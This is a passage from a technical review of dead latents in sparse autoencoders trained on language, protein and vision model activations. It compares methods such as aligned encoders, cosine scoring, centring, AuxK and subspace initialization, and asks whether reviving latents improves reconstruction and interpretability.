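Taking the dot product of both sides with d_i gives w_i · d_i = 1 for any A_i. For example, if d_i is (1, 0) and A_i is (0.2, 0.5), the encoder direction w_i becomes (1, 0.5). The decoder and both biases remain free.

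As a result, adding c times a latent's decoder direction to an activation raises the latent's pre-activation by exactly c. This constraint prevents a failure that can occur in ordinary training, where a strong penalty shrinks the encoder direction or turns it away from the decoder direction until the latent no longer responds to what it represents.

Latents can still die under the constraint. A latent with a perfect alignment score and an encoder bias of −100 will probably never fire. The constraint also gives a silent latent no gradient, because A_i and d_i affect the loss only through the latent's value. The method therefore has to work by preventing deaths, and the evidence that it does so comes from experiments, not from the geometry.

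The method cut the dead share from about 20% to almost none in runs on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. These runs used 50 million tokens, or about 24,400 updates. The L1 penalty rose gradually over the first 5,000 updates, but about 20% of latents still died without the method. Aligned autoencoders with 65,000 latents on the Gemma layer also kept their dead share low after 500 million tokens, so the benefit is less likely to come only from short training.

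Two further comparisons on the same models involve p-annealing and weight tying. P-annealing gradually replaces the L1 penalty with a function closer to a count of active latents. On its own, it left roughly 27% of 4,096 latents dead on Pythia-160M, and adding the alignment constraint brought that share close to zero. Weight tying keeps the encoder equal to the transposed decoder throughout training. It also reduced the number of dead latents, but worsened reconstruction. The alignment constraint, which is weaker than tying, therefore seems to be enough to keep latents alive, and it leaves the encoder freer to distinguish similar latents.

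### Cosine scoring

Naihin and Stambler change what the encoder measures. An ordinary pre-activation is a dot product, so it grows with the length of the activation vector as well as with how well the vector's direction matches the latent. Their score separates the two:

$$z_{\text{pre},i} = e^{\,b}\,\|x_c\|^{a}\cos(x_c, w_i) + b_{\text{enc},i},$$

where x_c is the activation after subtracting the decoder bias, and training sets the scale b and the exponent a. At a = 1 the score is an ordinary dot product up to a constant, and at a = 0 the length has no effect. Training starts from a = 0. In the version that the researchers recommend, each latent has its own exponent and scale.

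The length of a token's activation vector matters more in a BatchTopK autoencoder than in a TopK one, because BatchTopK selects the largest latent activations across the whole batch rather than for each token. Suppose a batch has 4,096 tokens and k is 80, so the autoencoder keeps 327,680 latent activations. A token whose vector is 100 times as long as the others has pre-activations 100 times as large. If the autoencoder has 16,384 latents, about 8,200 of that token's pre-activations are positive at the start of training, so just 40 such tokens could account for nearly all the activations kept. If these tokens' vectors all point in a similar direction, they activate the same half of the latents, and the other half gets no gradient.

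Starting the bias at the geometric median, as these runs do, does not prevent this, because the few long tokens remain far from it.

To see the effect on dead latents, Naihin and Stambler switched off AuxK and trained both kinds of autoencoder on 50 million tokens with k = 80. The autoencoders had 16,384 latents for Qwen3-8B and 9,216 for Gemma 2 2B.

| Subject model and layer | Dead with the ordinary score | Dead with the cosine score |
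|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, layer 9 | 61.0% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 82.8% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 27 | 78.3% | 28.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layers 7, 13 and 19 | 54% to 69% | 0.0% to 0.1% |

On Gemma 2 2B, the change eliminates nearly all dead latents. On Qwen3-8B, it helps at every layer, but most latents at layer 18 still die, so token length cannot be the main cause at that layer. When all latents shared a single exponent, the cosine score left 85.3% of latents dead at layer 18, slightly more than the ordinary score did.

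The encoder directions must have unit length. Without that constraint, 93% of latents died at layer 27. Nothing in the loss then limited the directions' lengths, so they drifted and brought back the kind of size difference that the cosine score was meant to remove.

With AuxK on, the difference in dead latents disappears. In the main run, with 500 million tokens from layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, neither score left any latents dead. The shared exponent in that run settled at about 0.26, so a token 100 times as long gets a score only about 3.3 times as high. The individual exponents averaged 0.08, and none exceeded 0.5. (The cosine autoencoders also did better at identifying known concepts, although both kinds had all their latents alive.)

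### Sparse decoder columns

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) restricts the decoder mainly to save storage. A random mask, fixed before training, allows each decoder direction to be nonzero in only a few coordinates. The encoder is the transpose of the decoder. On Qwen2.5-3B, with seven coordinates per latent, a full decoder would have 293 times as many learned values.

In principle, the mask should also limit the damage from a mean offset in a single coordinate. If each of 4,096 latents included seven of a layer's 512 coordinates, about 56 latents would include any given coordinate. If that coordinate always had a very large positive value, about 28 of those latents would fire on every input and the other 28 would be dead. With k = 64, the remaining 4,040 latents could still compete for the other 36 places in the top k. In an ordinary TopK autoencoder, every latent has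 some weight on that coordinate, so a large enough offset would leave only 64 alive. The mask would help less if the offset were spread over many coordinates.

The experiments were not set up to measure small shares of dead latents. In the main experiment, on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, Mendoza-Smith uses 200,000 training tokens and counts a latent as dead if it does not fire on 5,000 held-out tokens. A healthy latent that fires on average once in 5,000 tokens would have a 37% chance of being counted as dead. All the autoencoders in the comparison, with sparse or full decoders, also use resampling. The counts can therefore show whether a mask greatly increases the share of dead latents on the same activations, but they are not comparable with shares measured over 10 million tokens.

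### Majority death in language models without AuxK

In the baselines for cosine scoring, most latents were dead at all six language-model layers, three in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma 2 2B. Simon and colleagues found that every language model they tried could have an autoencoder with no dead latents. Both findings can be true, though they seem to contradict each other, because the settings differ so much.

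| Source | Activations | Width | Training tokens | Extra loss or reset for dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, baselines | GPT-2 small | several | 38 to 51 billion | resampling |
| Simon and colleagues, standard run | 14 models, 3 of them language models | 8,192 | 410 million | with and without AuxK |
| *Aligned Training*, baseline | Pythia-160M, Gemma 2 2B | 4,096 | 50 million | none |
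| Naihin and Stambler, main run | Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 65,536 | 500 million | AuxK |
| Naihin and Stambler, test without AuxK | Qwen3-8B | 16,384 | 50 million | none |
| Naihin and Stambler, test without AuxK | Gemma 2 2B | 9,216 | 50 million | none |

Training length is one obvious difference. The average latent would fire about 240,000 times in the Qwen3-8B test, compared with 3.2 million times in a standard run by Simon and colleagues. Latents that are dead because TopK excludes them often recover once the live ones have settled, but a 50-million-token run may end before that happens.

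The learning rates also differ. Naihin and Stambler used a single rate, 0.00005, taken from a common recipe, while Simon and colleagues searched for a good rate for each model. Simon and colleagues wanted to find out whether an autoencoder without dead latents is achievable, whereas the test without AuxK shows what happens with one plausible set of choices. Simon and colleagues also used three language models much smaller than Qwen3-8B, and trained TopK autoencoders instead of BatchTopK ones.

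The main Qwen3-8B run is consistent with their finding. At layer 18, 82.8% of latents were dead without AuxK and none were dead with it, even though the autoencoder trained with AuxK was four times as wide. The run with AuxK was also ten times as long, which may explain part of the difference. Still, dead latents are clearly not inevitable when training on this layer's activations.

In another Qwen3-8B run, 77.4% of latents were dead at layer 27 after 50 million tokens. This is so close to the 78.3% in the test without AuxK that AuxK may have been off in this run too. If so, the result is not evidence that AuxK fails on a newer language model.

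The closest comparison between two papers is on Gemma 2 2B. Both trained autoencoders on activations from the middle of the model, using 50 million tokens and without reviving dead latents. *Aligned Training* found about 20% of latents dead in a ReLU autoencoder with 4,096 latents at layer 12, while Naihin and Stambler found 54% or more dead in a BatchTopK autoencoder with 9,216 latents at layer 13. The differences in width, sparsity rule, sparsity level and learning rate could each explain part of the gap. Yet both papers reduced dead latents to nearly zero by changing only the encoder. *Aligned Training* loosely tied the encoder's direction to the decoder's, and Naihin and Stambler reduced the influence of token length.

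## What dead latents cost and what reviving them gains

Deleting a dead latent from a trained autoencoder changes none of its reconstructions, because the latent never contributed to any. Dead latents therefore matter only if the autoencoder could have learned more with them alive. One view is that they waste capacity and force the live latents to mix several concepts. Another is that they are spare units whose loss matters little, and that reviving them may only lower the number of dead latents.

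### Protein concepts in ESM3

Simon and colleagues tested how many known biological concepts an autoencoder with k = 16 captures at layer 24 of ESM3. They trained a linear probe to predict each concept from each latent alone, using 10,000 random Swiss-Prot sequences. A concept counts as captured if at least one latent reaches an F1 score above 0.7. F1 combines the share of a concept's examples that the latent detects with the share of its firings that are correct. For example, a latent that detects 80% of the examples and is correct in 65% of its firings has an F1 of about 0.72.

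The test used 187 of 833 available concepts, chosen because they had already reached an F1 above 0.3 in earlier work on ESM-2, so the counts are not shares of everything biologists have labelled in proteins. The selection gives the centred autoencoders no obvious advantage because it relied on a different subject model.

| Latents | Concepts captured, uncentred | Concepts captured, centred |
|---|---|---|
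| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The narrowest centred autoencoder captures 27 more concepts than an uncentred one with four times as many latents. This supports the first view, but centring keeps latents alive and also changes what the live ones respond to, since a latent that fires on every input because of the mean offset identifies no concept.

The table can't separate these effects without the number of live latents in each autoencoder. With k = 64, roughly 1,400 to 2,000 of the 8,192 latents at this layer survive without centring. If as many survived with k = 16, the uncentred autoencoder with 8,192 latents would have nearly as many live latents as the centred one with 2,048, and most of the gap would come from what those latents represent. But a smaller k usually leaves more latents dead, and if only a few hundred were alive, the shortage could explain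 the whole gap.

A third treatment, rescaling each token to a length of √d, cut the dead share at this layer from about 75% to 20%. The rescaled autoencoder had about three times as many live latents as the untreated one but captured fewer concepts. The extra latents may have helped so little because rescaling doesn't remove the offset.

### Recovering known directions

On synthetic data, researchers can compare an autoencoder's latents with the directions that generated the activations. For each true direction, Simon and colleagues found the highest cosine similarity with any decoder direction. The average of these values was 0.97 with centring and 0.38 without.

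A score of 0.38 is close to what an untrained autoencoder would get. The data have 50 dimensions, and among 100 random directions the best match to a given true one has a cosine of about 0.35. If 10 of 100 latents were alive and each matched a true direction perfectly, the average would be about 0.41, provided the calculation includes the dead latents' random directions. The live latents must therefore have missed the true directions as well without centring, so the offset did more damage than the number of dead latents suggests.

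Dead latents are also unusually harmful in this setting. There are exactly as many latents as true directions, so each dead latent leaves at least one direction without its own latent. A wide autoencoder on a real model may have more latents than it needs.

### The monosemanticity score

A latent is monosemantic if it responds to one concept. Pach and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measure this by asking whether the inputs that activate a latent resemble each other according to a separate model. Let a_n be the latent's value on input n, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let s_nm be the cosine similarity of the separate model's embeddings of inputs n and m. The score is the average similarity over all pairs, weighted by how strongly both inputs activate the latent:

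$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n\neq m} a_n a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m} a_n a_m}.$$

Suppose a latent fires equally strongly on three images whose pairwise similarities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Its score is 0.8. If one of the images is replaced by an unrelated one, with a similarity of 0.1 to the other two, and those two have a similarity of 0.9, the score falls to about 0.37. (The paper's printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. A latent that rarely fires would then always score near zero, but the paper reports scores up to 1.00, so the weighted average it describes in words is probably what it computed.)

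Pach and colleagues compared the score with human judgement by showing people the top images for two latents and asking which set was more focused on one thing. Across 1,000 questions, people chose the higher-scoring latent 79% of the time. Agreement was 56% when the scores differed by less than 0.1 and 94% when they differed by more than 0.8. The study covered only images, so it doesn't show that the score works equally well for proteins.

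Simon and colleagues applied the score to autoencoders with 8,192 latents, using ESM-2 to measure similarity for ESM3 and CLIP to measure it for DINOv3. On ESM3, centring raised the number of latents with a nonzero score from about 1,500 to about 5,000. It also doubled the number with a score above 0.5.

These figures support only half of the first view. The autoencoder gained many good latents after centring, but there is no sign that the live latents in the uncentred autoencoder had been forced to mix concepts. The number of scored latents more than tripled while the number scoring above 0.5 doubled, so a smaller share of them scored above 0.5 after centring.

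On DINOv3, almost none of the uncentred latents had a meaningful score, while most of the centred ones scored above zero. Simon and colleagues attribute the low scores to the high share of dead latents, so this comparison shows that more latents were usable with centring, but not whether the live uncentred ones mixed concepts.

### Reconstruction per live latent

Experiments that leave the activations unchanged better isolate the value of extra live latents. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang and colleagues compared plain TopK, AuxK and subspace initialization on the attention output of layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, using autoencoders with 32,768 latents. AuxK and subspace initialization each left fewer than 120 latents dead at the values of k shown here.

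| k | Live latents, plain TopK | Error, plain TopK | Error, AuxK | Error, subspace initialization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12,373 | 0.363 | 0.343 | 0.337 |
| 50 | 16,624 | 0.334 | 0.322 | 0.317 |
| 60 | 20,529 | 0.311 | 0.306 | 0.300 |
| 70 | 23,913 | 0.293 | 0.291 | 0.286 |

AuxK lowers the error by 5.5% at k = 40, where it revives the most latents, and by only 0.8% at k = 70, where it revives the fewest. This fits the idea that live latents are useful in themselves. The benefit is modest, though, since at k = 50 AuxK nearly doubles the number of live latents but lowers the error by only 3.4%.

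Subspace initialization lowers the error by a further 1.7% to 1.8% at every k. Nearly all latents are alive under both methods, so dead latents can't explain this difference. The latents may start in better directions, or AuxK's extra loss term may slightly harm reconstruction. Training with both methods together would help distinguish these explanations.

At layer 7, subspace initialization left 16% of latents dead and AuxK left almost none, but subspace initialization had the lower reconstruction error (0.289 versus 0.298). It also had the lower error at layer 15 at every width up to a million latents, although AuxK kept more latents alive at the largest widths.

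Wang and colleagues conclude that the latents AuxK revives contribute little to reconstruction. They also plot error against the number of live latents, and AuxK does worst, behind even plain TopK. That comparison is somewhat unfair to AuxK. Plain TopK leaves 87% of a million latents dead, so its roughly 130,000 live latents come from a much larger pool than those of an AuxK autoencoder with about the same number alive, and they may be better simply for that reason.

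If dead latents waste capacity, adding width should help little when most of the new latents die. MacMillan and Ouellette found that greater width had no measurable effect on the error in the sparser runs of their weather-model autoencoders, and they suggest that unrevived latents may be the reason.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether subspace initialization produces worse latents. In a blinded test of 50 latents from each method, they rated the consistency of each latent's activating examples from 1 to 5. With subspace initialization, 31 latents scored 4 or 5, compared with 30 for plain TopK, though a sample this small could miss a difference of nearly 20 percentage points. About half the latents die under plain TopK in their standard setup, but the surviving ones were about as consistent as those from the almost fully live dictionary that subspace initialization produces. As on ESM3,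 dead latents seem to reduce the number of concepts the autoencoder represents without making the remaining latents noticeably more mixed.

### Poor latents in a fully live dictionary

Having few dead latents does not guarantee a good dictionary. Naihin and Stambler compared the ordinary dot product with their cosine score, which reduces the influence of the length of a token's activation vector. They used each to score latents in autoencoders with 65,536 latents, trained on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B. With AuxK on, at least 99% of latents were alive under either score, and both types of autoencoder explained about 77% of the variance.

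They then measured how accurately the single best latent could classify text, for example by language or sentiment, on eight datasets. Average accuracy was 66.7% with the ordinary score and 81.3% with the cosine score, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 1.3 points over three training runs. Neither dead latents nor better reconstruction can explain a gap this large.

To find the source of the gap, Naihin and Stambler matched latents from the two autoencoders that fired on the same tokens and had similar decoder directions. They found matches for 8,661 of the ordinary autoencoder's latents. When they used only the matched latents, the gap in one representative pair of runs fell from 14.9 points to 2.0. Most of the gain therefore came from latents that the ordinary autoencoder had not learned.

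The other 55,789 live latents in the ordinary autoencoder fired mainly on long activation vectors, with 86% of their activations on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors. Naihin and Stambler conclude that only 13.4% of the live latents encode a direction, but that figure is the share with a match in the cosine autoencoder. A latent for a real concept that the cosine autoencoder missed would count as a length detector. A language model judged about 20% of the latents in each autoencoder interpretable, so the unmatched ones may represent something that the eight datasets don't test.

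In shorter runs without AuxK, the cosine autoencoders had fewer dead latents and explained 1.6 to 7.6 percentage points more of the variance, depending on the layer. When nearly all latents were alive in both kinds of autoencoder, this reconstruction advantage disappeared but the gap in classification remained. Reviving latents can therefore improve reconstruction without making the autoencoder learn the missing concepts.

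*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) freezes part of the autoencoder during training. With a frozen decoder, 0.5% of latents were dead, and with a frozen encoder 1% were, compared with 0.1% after full training. These autoencoders had 160 active latents per input, which makes it easier to keep latents alive. The frozen encoder was a random projection, so training did not determine when its latents fired. In the BatchTopK version, about 30% of those latents still scored above 0.7 on an automated interpretability test. So neither a low share of dead latents nor a fair number of interpretable ones shows that training found the concepts the subject model uses.

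### Whether revived latents are interpretable or redundant

None of these experiments followed individual latents from death to revival to see what they became. Comparisons of whole dictionaries can miss duplicates, because two copies of one latent both count as alive and both look interpretable. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the share of latents that are neither dead nor duplicated. A method that revived 10,000 latents as copies of existing ones would greatly reduce the share of dead latents without improving this measure.

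Similar doubts apply to latents that appear in only one of several training runs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that most of these have low or average interpretability scores, though a significant fraction score highly. So even ordinary training produces a mix of useful and poor extra latents.

Some latents listed as dead are already useful without retraining. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reports that up to 29% of latents are dead in some autoencoders for Gemma 2, according to Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents. The researchers sampled 1,850 of these dead latents from Gemma 2 2B, identified the words each one makes the language model more or less likely to produce, and wrote prompts based on those words. In this sample, 62% of the residual-stream latents and 9% of the MLP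 latents activated on at least one prompt, and many of these were easy to interpret. The method changed no weights, so the catalogue's text sample had missed the inputs that activate these latents.

Latents that rarely fire can be as interpretable as common ones. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found no correlation between how often a latent fires and how interpretable it is. One of the most interpretable latents, for a raised diaphragm on a chest X-ray, fired on only 159 of 500,000 samples. A revival method that overwrites rarely firing latents could destroy latents like this one.

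Sparse autoencoders with fewer near-dead latents do not always reconstruct better. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the training variants that reconstructed better had more near-dead latents, with rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.78 under two definitions. This result is exploratory, covers only nine variants on one layer of a small language model, and does not show that near-dead latents improve reconstruction.
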